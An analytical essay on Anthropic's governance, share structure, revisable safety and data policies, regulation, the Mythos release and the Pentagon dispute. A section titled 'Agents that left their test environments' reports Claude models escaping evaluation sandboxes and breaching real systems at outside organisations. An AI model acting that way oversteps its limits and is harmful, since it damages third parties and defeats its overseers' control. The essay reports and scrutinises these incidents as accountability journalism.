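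In practice, the trust's majority has been less secure than this suggests. Its fourth director, Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, joined in April, but Jay Kreps, another of the four, resigned in May. His seat was still empty on 7 October, when *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a LessWrong post by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), listed the board's members. With six directors, a vote could split three to three, and the charter let the chief executive, Dario Amodei, break a tie. For more than four months, he could have decided a vote even if all the trust's directors disagreed with him.

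The trustees can elect and remove directors, but Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) notes that the prospectus explicitly denies them any authority over strategy or daily management. If they thought a new model was too dangerous to release, they could advise the board, and if it ignored them they could replace four of its members. The new directors could then overrule or dismiss the chief executive. This threat is powerful, but carrying it out could take longer than releasing a model, which a company can do in an afternoon.

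Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, had not seen any explicit rule that such decisions must go to the board. OpenAI is clearer, because its agreement with California's attorney general lets its Safety and Security Committee halt a model's release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. Anthropic's board also has a safety and risk committee, whose members in October were Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official.

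Frazier called the choice of trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". The founders helped pick the first trustees, which could help preserve the mission or make the trustees less independent. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists the four trustees who held office in October, when a fifth seat was empty. Neil "Buddy" Shah runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, Richard Fontaine heads a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke chaired the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs is a physicist at Harvard who advises the government on security.

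The trustees are distinguished, but none has made a career in AI safety research, although the prospectus puts AI safety first among the kinds of expertise the trust should have. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a detailed and mostly critical reading of the prospectus, concludes that the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The first five trustees did include Paul Christiano, a leading researcher on how to make AI systems do what people intend. He joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September 2026. A defender could say that the trustees' main job is to choose good directors, and that a former central banker knows more than most researchers about resisting pressure. That's fair, but the trustees still depend on others to tell them when a model is dangerous.

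Shareholders could also take away the trust's power. When Anthropic introduced the trust in 2023, it described a failsafe under which a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the arrangement without the trustees' consent. The size of that supermajority matters, but outsiders could not check it. As loops found, the charter before the share offering contained no such override, so it had to be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published by 7 October. In June Fortune (2026) reported on a legal paper that called the investors' power to end the trust its weakness but still judged Anthropic's structure better than OpenAI's.

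The share offering changed who could use this power. On Mowshowitz's reading, the founders and employees can now overrule the trust if they act together. This reduces the most obvious danger, that outside investors who want faster profits will abolish it. But the trust was also meant to check the people who run the company, who can now remove that check with their staff's support. Many employees also own shares, so a decision that cost Anthropic a lot of money would cost them money too.

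In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, as it had the legal right to do, but he returned four days later after employees revolted and investors applied pressure. Most of the directors who had removed him left. An independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to a dispute over safety. Anthropic has limited investors' power over its board by taking away most of their votes. But it has given employees formal votes, which OpenAI's staff did not need to help get Altman reinstated.

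### What public shareholders bought

Anthropic has five classes of stock, and only Class A was for sale to the public in November.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and the founders | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects and removes four of the seven directors | No |
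| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters only | No |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires one | Yes |

The general vote decides shareholder proposals and elects the three directors whom the trust doesn't choose. The founders hold 50.1% of this vote, so they win whenever they agree. That percentage doesn't fall when the company issues more shares or when the founders give away their own. If most of the founders can't agree, their votes are divided in the same proportion as the Class A votes, so public shareholders have the most influence when the founders disagree.

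Large investors are just as powerless in a formal vote. Zinner reports that Amazon owns 14.6% of Anthropic and Google 13.4%, all of it in Class N stock. But both companies have contracts with Anthropic, as do its other suppliers of chips and computing power, and some of these contracts set conditions for when Anthropic can draw on the suppliers' financing. A supplier could use those conditions to put pressure on Anthropic, though Zinner found no evidence that any has.

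The founders' share ends once fewer than three of the seven have remained in their joint company for 90 days. Public shareholders would then decide the three seats. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, explains that the board would at that point divide into three groups serving three-year terms, so no single election could replace it. The trust's share never expires. If it somehow passed to an owner who did not care about the mission, the directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions, but that duty is hard to enforce.

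The trust exists to provide independence, but its control of most of the board also exempts Anthropic from a Nasdaq independence rule, according to the same report. Nasdaq classes Anthropic as a "controlled company", so it doesn't need an independent committee to nominate directors. Anthropic has used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei on its nominating committee. The trustees must notify that committee before they appoint a new trustee, so she learns in advance who is about to join the body that oversees the company she runs, though she can't veto the choice.

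Investors' views on this are hard to judge. In June Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that the duty to balance might lead some investors to value the shares less, but investors still bought about $81 billion of them. Lichtenberg cites figures that might reassure them from Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida. Since 1980, newly listed technology companies with unequal voting rights have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over three years, while those with equal votes trailed by 2.4 points. But founders can demand extra votes most easily when many investors want to own their company, so strong prospects may explain both the votes and the returns.

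The public also has an indirect stake. Anthropic put 846.8 million Class N shares, about 5% of the company and worth some $70 billion at the offer price, into its own Public Benefit Fund. The gift doesn't require Anthropic to change how it builds or releases models.

### Promises the company can change by itself

Anthropic's published policies are the documents that deal directly with models and customers. The most important is its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023. Anthropic tests each new model for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. If a model's abilities cross a threshold, it needs stronger safeguards against misuse and theft. In the original version, Anthropic promised to pause training or delay release if its safeguards were not ready in time.

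Anthropic has revised the policy several times. In May 2025 it narrowed the security standard for its more dangerous models to no longer cover sophisticated insiders, and about a week later it released the first model to which the standard applied. The biggest revision came on 24 February 2026, ten weeks before the Stanford talk, and Amodei did not mention it there. According to *the trust*, an unsigned blog post and therefore weak evidence for the details, Anthropic replaced the categorical duty to stop with one that applies only if the company is leading the race and the risk of catastrophe is material. Under that rule, Anthropic does not have to stop if a competitor is level or ahead, however dangerous Anthropic's own model is.

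In the post, Anthropic also gives its reasons, which were that its ambiguous thresholds were muddling the public case for safety, that hostility to regulation had made the promise easy to attack, and that the strictest safeguards needed the whole industry to adopt them. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic and is married to Daniela Amodei, also argued that the strict rule had put pressure on teams to play down what their models could do, since admitting to a dangerous ability could halt their work. Any rule has this weakness if the company itself measures whether the rule has been triggered, but that is at least as good a reason to have someone else do the measuring as it is to relax the rule.

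Anthropic can alter this policy alone. The board approves changes after consulting the trust, and consulting is not the same as obtaining consent.

Anthropic is even less bound to keep advertising out of Claude. In February 2026 it pledged that Claude would stay free of advertisements and that advertisers would not influence Claude's answers, but added that it would be open about its reasons if it ever needed to revisit this. Amodei's reason for the policy is that people tell an AI model things they wouldn't post on Instagram. That is a good reason, and it would be just as good if the company were short of money, but nothing in the pledge would stop Anthropic from selling advertisements then.

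Amodei told the students that people should hold companies accountable for how they use customers' data. Anthropic changed its own policy on this in 2025. Until then, it generally did not train its models on conversations with ordinary users unless they had given feedback or its safety systems had flagged the exchange. In August 2025 it announced that it would train on new and resumed chats from its free and paid consumer plans unless the user declined. A pop-up window asked users to choose, but the switch allowing training was already on. Users could turn it off with one click, though anyone who didn't notice it could have sensitive chats, such as ones about their health, used for training. Anthropic now keeps data from users who left the switch on for up to five years instead of 30 days.

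The change did not apply to businesses, schools or developers who use the API, because Anthropic's commercial terms bar it from training on their content. A large customer can negotiate its own contract and hold Anthropic to it until it expires, while consumers have to accept the terms or stop using the service.

Promises like these have some legal force. Under American consumer protection law, the Federal Trade Commission can act against a company for deceiving its customers if it says it does not sell advertising or use certain data but secretly does. The commission has also warned companies against quietly changing their terms to use data they have already collected. But because the law punishes deception, a company can usually change its policy if it announces the change openly and applies it only from then on.

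### "Sensible regulation"

Only rules from outside would bind Anthropic in a way it could not undo. When a student asked Amodei about such rules, she said that "sensible regulation" would have to play a part in AI, and that the previous generation of technologies probably needed slightly more of it. She also wanted companies to have room to try things. Ideally, she said, companies and regulators would work together, because companies see how people abuse the technology and regulators know how to write enforceable rules. Almost nobody opposes sensible regulation, so we have to look at what Anthropic has asked for.

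Her brother has been far more specific. *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic's internal safety efforts* (Deutscher, 2026) summarises his essay of 30 November. He wants the law to require a risk assessment whenever a company starts developing a new model or deploys one internally, with a federal agency or a licensed outside body checking the work. Auditors would have "employee-like access" to the companies and would stage cyberattacks to see whether anyone could steal a model. The government would block models that passed certain ability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Without such auditors, he wrote, it is "difficult for the public to trust what AI companies say about their safety". These proposals are much less comfortable for a company than working hand in hand. They also address Karnofsky's difficulty, because people with nothing to lose from the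 answer would help measure the danger.

State laws require less. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, report serious incidents within 15 days, and protect whistleblowers. They can change the framework, but must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. Anthropic keeps a separate document to meet the framework requirement and treats its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, shortens the deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours. A similar Illinois law takes effect at the same time. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits, starting in 2028. None of these laws requires a company to get a regulator's permission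 before releasing a model.

Anthropic endorsed the California law in September 2025, while saying that it would prefer a federal standard. In October 2026 a draft federal bill by Anthropic leaked, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, judged it not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law. There is a reasonable case for one national rule, since an AI model is the same in every state and 50 sets of paperwork would burden small companies most. But the states have already passed their laws, while Dario Amodei's thresholds and auditors are still proposals. If Congress overrode the state laws without enacting his proposals, Anthropic would have fewer outside rules to obey than it has now.

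## When safety and revenue have pulled apart at Anthropic

Amodei based her argument on Anthropic's customers rather than on charters or regulators. In McDowell's transcript, she says that most of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses, which dislike risk and will therefore pay for a model that behaves reliably. In her view, the work that makes Claude safer also makes it easier to sell.

Some customers agree. Nick Johnston, who runs technology partnerships at the software company Salesforce, told Kahn (2025), in *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'*, that Salesforce's own customers, especially in finance and health care, had pushed it towards Anthropic because they thought Claude was more secure than its competitors. But Kahn also found that Claude had won business customers largely by being better at their work, above all at writing code. Figma, a design software company, chose Claude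 for one product because of the quality of its code, and kept OpenAI's and Google's models for other features. A model that follows instructions and rarely invents things is both safer and better at the job, so we can't tell from its sales whether customers are paying for safety or performance.

The argument also covers only part of what Amodei means by safety. At Stanford she listed weapons and cyberattacks among the harms, and most victims of these are not Claude customers.

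| Harm | Who suffers | What the paying customer wants |
|---|---|---|
| Claude invents a figure in a financial report | The business that relies on the report | Prevention |
| An outsider tricks Claude into revealing a company's secrets | The company | Prevention |
| A criminal uses Claude to attack a hospital | The hospital and its patients | Help with the attack, since the criminal is the customer |
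| A government uses Claude to watch its citizens | The citizens | Freedom to use Claude as it likes |
| Anthropic trains Claude on pirated books | The authors | A better model |

A bank will pay for Claude not to invent figures, but it has much less reason to pay extra to keep a stranger from using Claude to attack a hospital. Banks are targets of cyberattacks too, so they benefit when Anthropic refuses to help attackers, but they get that benefit whether they buy Claude or a cheaper model. Economists call costs that fall on outsiders externalities, a word Amodei used when she talked about social media but not when she explained why safety is good for business.

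The law can make such harm expensive. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors over its use of libraries of pirated books, and Kahn notes that losing in court might have bankrupted the company. Customers had not pressed Anthropic to act, so the authors had to sue. Claude's sales grew roughly tenfold that year.

But a company can't lose more than it owns. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports a warning in Anthropic's prospectus that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what any single insurer, and perhaps the whole insurance industry, can cover. If an accident did $5 trillion of damage, a company worth $1.75 trillion could pay for about a third of it, so even a well-informed company acting only in its own interest would take too little care. *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*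 (Chakravorti, 2026) criticizes the company for saying little there about the risks to everyone else. That is normal for a prospectus, which exists to inform investors, but the public has to look elsewhere for information about the other risks.

Amodei's one qualification was that "the tension is about time" now that models improve so quickly. On this view, Anthropic and its customers want the same safe model and disagree only about how long the checks should take. That fairly describes her example, the model called Mythos, but she did not mention Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, public since February, which it doesn't describe.

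### Mythos and Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026, a month before the talk, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it would not put on general sale. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, and had already found thousands of serious ones, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Criminals with the same model could have found these flaws first.

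Anthropic instead gave access to 11 partners, including Apple, Microsoft, Google and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. The arrangement, called Project Glasswing, was meant to let them look for flaws in their own systems and fix them before attackers had comparable tools. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to groups that maintain open-source software, which often has few paid staff.

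In a later update on the project, Anthropic reported that it had scanned more than 1,000 open-source codebases and found 23,019 suspected flaws, 6,202 of them of high or critical severity. These are the model's own estimates, and some will be false alarms. But the maintainers of OpenBSD and two other widely used programs had already patched the flaws that Anthropic described in April, so the danger was real and not just marketing.

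The cost of the delay is much harder to estimate. Anthropic values the free use at its selling price, which is presumably well above what it costs to run the model. The bigger loss would be the sales it could have made to everyone else, which nobody outside the company can quantify. Those sales may have been smaller than they seem, because a company that can't serve all the demand for its existing models loses less by holding back another one. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, an analyst points out that when Anthropic is short of computing power, it has to limit usage or put off new customers.

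Anthropic also gained publicity, since saying that your product is too powerful to sell is a good way to advertise it. Nolan (2026), in *What Anthropic's too-dangerous-to-release AI model means for its upcoming IPO*, called holding back a product an unusual position for a company worth about $380 billion that was preparing to sell shares, but one that could benefit the company in the long run. It is reasonable to suspect that publicity was a motive, but the precaution could still have been necessary. Willison, an independent developer who was among those denied access, thought the risks were credible and that giving trusted teams extra time was a reasonable trade-off.

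After a nine-week wait, Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June. It uses the same underlying model as the new restricted version, Mythos 5. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Fable 5 passes risky requests in fields such as cybersecurity or biology to an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic set the filter cautiously, so some legitimate scientists and security staff would also get the weaker model. They were paying twice the price of Anthropic's Opus models and getting worse answers so that other people would be safer. The filter continues to make the product worse for these customers, and a customer-driven company would be tempted to loosen it.

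At Stanford, Amodei had set a stricter condition, saying that release would be irresponsible until Anthropic was confident that "all of the patching that needs to be done has been done". Fable 5 went on sale 33 days later. Anthropic had written in April that defending the world's software might take years, so the patching was surely not finished. Its written promise, however, was to wait for safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous outputs, and it decided that it now had them. Good safeguards do make the patching less urgent, because they stop people from using Fable 5 to exploit unpatched flaws. But that depends on how well the safeguards work, and Anthropic made that judgment itself, eight days after announcing that it had filed the first paperwork for its share offering. Nothing public shows that the offering hurried the release.

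Anthropic has since widened access to the less restricted models. In October it set up three tiers so that security professionals could apply for the level that suited their work.

Mythos therefore supports Amodei's claim that Anthropic will delay a product for the sake of people who aren't its customers, though the delay lasted nine weeks and came while revenue was growing very fast.

### The Pentagon

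Kahn reports that in July 2025 Anthropic accepted a two-year, $200 million Pentagon contract to develop AI for national security. The two then disagreed over the terms of use. According to Nolan, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for every lawful purpose, because that would include mass surveillance within the United States and fully autonomous weapons.

In February 2026 President Trump said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The Department of War, as the Pentagon now calls itself, also declared Anthropic a "supply-chain risk", a label that can lead defence contractors to avoid the company too. Anthropic sued. In August a federal district court largely agreed, ruling that the government had retaliated against the company and violated its right to free speech. In September a divided panel of the appeals court in Washington upheld the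 label, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case.

More time would not have settled this disagreement, because the customer knew what it wanted and Anthropic refused. The refusal protects people whom a government might watch or an autonomous weapon might kill, and those people pay Anthropic nothing. Amodei's argument about cautious business customers gives no reason to expect such a refusal, so the refusal is better evidence of the company's values than anything she described on stage.

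The contract was worth about $100 million a year, or 1% of Anthropic's annualised revenue at the end of 2025 (what it would earn in a year if it kept earning at its recent rate). The wider risk is larger. Anthropic told investors that, whatever the courts decide, the fight could seriously damage its reputation and lead customers to delay buying Claude, buy something else, or demand extra protection in their contracts.

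Anthropic may also have benefited from the refusal, among employees and customers who admired it. But it could not have counted on those benefits when it opposed its own government. They don't make the decision less principled, though they do make its cost harder to calculate.

### Agents that left their test environments

The cases above involve deliberate choices. In the summer of 2026 Anthropic found that it had also harmed outsiders by accident.

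On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into another company's systems. Two days later Anthropic began reviewing the records of its own cybersecurity tests, according to Alspach's *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack* (2026). Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 test runs, and on 30 July it announced in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had reached the internet from tests and then gained unauthorised access to real systems at three organisations.

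Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that one model got into a live database, another published malicious software that 15 real systems then downloaded, and a third scanned about 9,000 targets. Two of the three were Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5, and the other was for internal research. Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding with a testing partner, which had left the test environment connected to the internet.

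Amodei wanted AI companies to imagine harms in advance, but this one was easy to foresee. A company that tests whether its models can attack computers knows it has to keep them away from other people's computers. The failure was in the routine work of checking the connection and reading the records, and Anthropic did not notice it until a competitor's admission prompted it to look.

Once Anthropic looked, it did so thoroughly and published what it found, which few companies would want to do while preparing to sell shares. It then tightened its procedures. *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Live-System Tests* (Abdullahi, 2026) lists real-time monitoring, stronger isolation for tests and stricter controls on training. About a week later, *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026) reported that Anthropic had found a fourth case.

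These incidents could become expensive for Anthropic because regulators have started to look into them. CBS News, in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026), reported that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had demanded documents from both companies. Later in October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, and Anthropic said the inquiry could bring significant costs and changes to its models' design. In early December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies, possibly before the end of the month. Some lawyers argue that the European AI law exempts testing of this kind because it is research.

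Neither regulator had announced a penalty by early December. If penalties follow, containing a test properly will make business sense as well as being a duty. Amodei's claim that safety pays would then be truer than it is today, though because of regulators rather than customers.

### Revenue, the share offering and what one company can show

None of this stopped Anthropic from growing. Its annualised revenue was close to $10 billion at the end of 2025 and had reached $47 billion before the share offering, according to SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure*. Quiroz-Gutierrez, in *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei is steering a possible $2 trillion IPO*, reports revenue of $16.8 billion for the third quarter of 2026 alone, a rate of about $67 billion a year, and an adjusted profit, which leaves out some costs. On 19 November Anthropic went public in the largest initial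 share offering on record. The shares rose 17% on the first day, valuing the company at roughly $1.75 trillion, the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026).

This shows that a company can restrict a dangerous model, refuse a government's terms and still become enormously valuable. It does not show that the conduct caused the success, because there is no otherwise identical company that behaved worse to compare Anthropic with. A less careful Anthropic might have grown more slowly because businesses distrusted it, or faster because it sold Mythos in April and kept the Pentagon as a customer. Studies of many firms try to get around this problem and have found only a weak link between conduct and profit.

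OpenAI is the nearest thing to a comparison. By Kahn's account, in the summer of 2025 Anthropic earned $3.1 billion from its API and OpenAI earned $2.9 billion from its own. Both APIs mostly serve businesses. If business customers paid mainly for safety and thought Anthropic much safer than OpenAI, we would expect a wider gap. But they may have thought OpenAI was safe enough.

Anthropic's revenue grew by about 45% during the third quarter of 2026, which Mowshowitz considers disappointing by the company's standards. He thinks the main reason was the quality of its models in practical use, because customers disliked several versions of Opus and a rival model from OpenAI was impressive. The agent incidents were also disclosed that quarter, so worries about safety may have played some part. But if Mowshowitz is right, sales depend on whether Claude is the best tool for the job, and Anthropic's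 care about safety doesn't make up for a weaker model.

A better business argument for protecting outsiders than the one Amodei gave is that it may help Anthropic keep its employees. Kahn reports that Anthropic's mission made it easier to keep researchers when Meta was said to be offering some of them pay worth hundreds of millions of dollars. All seven founders were still at Anthropic. A researcher may care whether Claude helps someone build a weapon, even if a bank that buys Claude does not. If the best researchers care about this and can easily leave, the company has a commercial reason to care too. This account is plausible, but it comes from a company with an interest in telling it, and employees whose shares have made them rich may find it harder to leave.

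### The careful company and its rivals

After the talk, Zukauskaite raised the problem that a careful company may fall behind. Suppose two AI companies each have a new model ready and could spend two months making it safer. If both wait, neither loses customers to the other, but if only one waits, the other takes its customers. Each therefore does better by releasing at once, whatever its rival does, and the public gets two unsafe models even though both companies would have preferred to wait together. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Good intentions don't remove it, because a company that keeps waiting alone may lose its influence over what anyone releases.

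Dario Amodei has put the choice in similar terms. *'Either you betray your values, or you become irrelevant'* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) featured his remark as a quotation of the day in July 2026.

Anthropic's usual answer is that it can start a "race to the top". If it adopts a safety practice and still prospers, customers, employees and governments will ask its rivals why they don't do the same, and the rivals will copy it to avoid looking worse. In the example above, the company that released at once would lose customers as a result, or at least attract fewer. Something similar happens in other industries. Cao, Liang and Zhan's study of shareholder votes found that companies improved their conduct after a competitor committed to better conduct.

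There are signs of it in AI. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI published a comparable framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. Governments were asking for such documents in the same period, so Anthropic can't claim all the credit. More recently, Axios noted that OpenAI, like Anthropic, gives its most capable models for cybersecurity to vetted researchers, government partners and companies before anyone else gets unrestricted use. Whether OpenAI copied Anthropic or reached the same conclusion independently, Anthropic was not the only company taking this precaution.

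These practices cost a company fairly little, however. A framework is inexpensive to publish, and a company that restricts a model to selected partners can still charge them. The race to the top works less well for a measure that means giving up the lead, since a rival gains more by ignoring it than by copying it. For example, Anthropic cited pressure from competitors and the lack of regulation when it dropped its promise to stop training if its safeguards were not good enough, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. OpenAI had already written in April 2025 that it might relax its requirements if another company released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. Both companies' rules now depend partly on what their rivals do, so each can cite the other to justify going ahead.

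Anthropic's plans increase the tension between safety and revenue. On Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, the core of the business plan is to use AI to build better AI, and the company says it will lose to its rivals if it does not succeed. Nolan quotes warnings about this method from the same document. Claude already writes much of Anthropic's code and does a growing share of its research, including safety research, and a model with the wrong aims could undermine that work.

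An old objection to Anthropic's whole strategy is that building models as powerful as anyone's adds a strong competitor to the race and makes rivals feel they must hurry to keep up. Anthropic's defenders reply that the others would be racing anyway, and that a company at the front learns things about dangerous models that no outsider can. Both replies are probably true. The objection has become stronger as Anthropic has grown, because when it was a small lab it could say with some justification that it was only keeping up.

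The companies could escape the dilemma by agreeing to slow down together. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic would let in outside evaluators without waiting for others, but would slow down only if the whole industry did. Such an agreement would be risky because American competition law bars competitors from agreeing to restrict what they sell, even for a good cause, unless the law makes an exception.

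The risk became concrete on 18 September 2026. The Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) that subscribers to the companies' chatbots had sued all four, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. Dario Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver to let companies hold safety talks, while Sam Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. The subscribers face an obvious difficulty, because leaders can each call for a slowdown without agreeing to one, and the companies have hardly slowed. But the threat of a lawsuit may be enough to make lawyers nervous about private talks.

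It also complicates Daniela Amodei's picture of the customer, because these paying customers complain that the companies might improve their products too slowly.

### The computing bet

When a student asked about an AI bubble, Amodei named another source of pressure, the need to buy computing power far in advance. She called working under these conditions "a little bit harrowing", except for Google, which has plenty of other money. She said there would be a problem if revenue stopped growing as it had.

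In a February interview that Fortune reported, her brother had explained the risk of buying too much computing. Anthropic's revenue had been growing tenfold a year and was running at about $10 billion. Two more years of that growth would take it to $1 trillion. Because a data centre takes one or two years to build and reserve, a company that believed in the trend would have to order $1 trillion of computing now. If revenue then reached only $800 billion, he said, nothing could save the company from bankruptcy. If revenue grew fivefold a year, it would reach $250 billion, a quarter of the bill. He therefore preferred to buy less and accept that Anthropic might sometimes have to turn customers away. He accused unnamed rivals of spending without understanding the risk.

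The caution was relative. In late 2025, according to Kahn, Anthropic had told investors that it might spend $78 billion on computing through 2028 in an optimistic case, and Daniela Amodei called the company a minor player in computing. By October 2026 its commitments were roughly $800 billion, by Mowshowitz's count. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the commitments may run well beyond 2028. But $800 billion is about 12 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate, so Anthropic has to keep growing quickly to pay for its commitments.

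Such commitments add to the pressure to release new models because Anthropic has to pay whether or not a new model is on sale. As an illustration, if it paid the $800 billion evenly over ten years, it would pay about $220 million a day, or nearly $14 billion over a delay as long as the one for Mythos. Not all of this money would be wasted, since the same chips can run older models or test the new one. But the company would have to pay the whole amount while earning less than it had planned. Each week it delays a model out of caution therefore costs more than it did before it signed the contracts, when it could still save money by growing more slowly.

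The need for capital has already strained Anthropic's principles once. In the summer of 2025, Dario Amodei told employees in a message that Wired later published that he was reluctantly seeking money from Persian Gulf states, though he has long warned of what authoritarian governments might do with powerful AI. He wrote that it was difficult to run a business on the principle that no bad person should ever profit from its success. The message was honest, and it shows that the need for capital outweighed his concerns.

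Anthropic is under less immediate financial strain than the size of its commitments suggests. Mowshowitz found that it had $131 billion on hand before the share offering, which brought in more, and that its operations generated cash in the first half of 2026. With those reserves, it could afford to hold back a model for a few months, and its directors could defend the decision to shareholders.

The danger would come later, if growth slowed while the payments kept rising. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, advises investors to ask whether the people who can pause a release would keep that authority after the company missed a revenue target. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, told Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, that the real test will come if the public benefit becomes costly. Anthropic passed one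 such test in its quarrel with the Pentagon, when the lost contract was about 1% of its revenue. It has not yet had to choose between releasing a dangerous model and missing a payment.

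## Does AI complement workers or replace them? Usage records and hiring data

Amodei cited the Anthropic Economic Index as evidence that AI complements workers. According to McDowell's transcript, she called AI "an enabler of work" that replaces it in only a "vanishingly small number of cases", mostly in customer service. She joked that nobody who emails Comcast, the American cable company, will reach a human again, but acknowledged that this might have been just as true five years ago.

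The Index shows what people ask Claude to do and how much of the task they hand over, but we need employment records to find out whether anyone lost a job or never got one.

### How the Economic Index sorts conversations

*Learning curves*, which Anthropic (2026) published on 24 March, was the latest edition when Amodei spoke. It uses a sample of 1 million conversations from 5 to 12 February, drawn from Claude.ai, the chat product, and from the API. An AI model labels the conversations and the researchers work with the totals, so they don't need to read individual conversations.

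One label matches the conversation to a task in O*NET, the US government's catalogue of what people do in each occupation. A request to fix a faulty program, for example, would match a task listed for programmers. Another describes how the user and Claude worked together. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) defines five types of interaction and sorts them into two groups.

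| Type | What happens | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Directive | The user hands Claude a whole task, with very little back-and-forth | Automation |
| Feedback loop | Claude does the task, and the user gives it feedback as needed | Automation |
| Task iteration | The user and Claude improve a piece of work together | Augmentation |
| Validation | The user asks Claude to comment on work the user has done | Augmentation |
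| Learning | The user asks for information or an explanation | Augmentation |

Augmentation made up 52% of Claude conversations in November 2025, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Says Most Gen AI Use Still Involves Human Oversight*, and about 53% of those on Claude.ai in February 2026. These figures narrowly support Amodei's "mostly", though automation was slightly ahead in August 2025. The result also depends on which model labels the conversations. Appel and colleagues got 49% automation when they labelled the August conversations with a newer version of Claude, and 45% with an older version. That four-point difference is larger than the margin of about three points by which augmentation passed one half in February.

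Many of these conversations also aren't about work. In February, 42% of Claude.ai conversations were personal and 12% were coursework, which leaves 46% for work. A question about last night's football score would count as learning, and therefore as augmentation, though it doesn't help anyone do their job. The small rise in augmentation since November came from more learning and validation. Over the same months, Claude.ai received more simple factual questions about things like sport and the weather, so part of the rise may come from people using Claude as a search engine.

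API use looks very different, because often no person takes part in the exchange. Appel and colleagues put automation at 77% of API use in August 2025. Anthropic then reported that this share had fallen sharply by February, while augmentation had risen only slightly. If both are right, more of the traffic must have fitted neither category. A likely reason is the growth of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which by then made up a large part of the sampled API traffic. Claude Code splits a programming job into many small calls, and the Index labels each one as a separate task. A fragment of an automated job may not look like automation on its own, so the fall doesn't show that businesses were working more closely with Claude.

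The overall share of augmentation depends on the weight given to chat and API use. In a hypothetical case, augmentation makes up 53% of chat use and either 25% or 45% of API use.

| Weight given to chat | Overall augmentation if the API's share is 25% | Overall augmentation if the API's share is 45% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50% | 52% |
| 50% | 39% | 49% |
| 10% | 28% | 46% |

With the lower API figure, chat would need about 89% of the weight for augmentation to remain the majority. No choice of weights is obviously correct. If we count conversations, a bedtime story counts the same as a merger contract, and if we count API calls, an agent that splits one job into hundreds of pieces is counted hundreds of times. Weighting by revenue would favour business use, since businesses supply most of Anthropic's income. Amodei's "mostly" is therefore true of the chat product but doubtful for Claude as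 a whole.

None of these shares is vanishingly small. Amodei may have been thinking of whole occupations instead of conversations. In the first edition of the Index, in February 2025, Anthropic found that people used Claude for at least three-quarters of the tasks in only about 4% of occupations. But this figure measures how widely people use Claude across an occupation's tasks, so a task can count even if most people in the occupation still do it by hand. An occupation can also shrink long before AI does three-quarters of its work. By the March 2026 edition, people had used Claude for at least a quarter of the tasks in about 49% of jobs.

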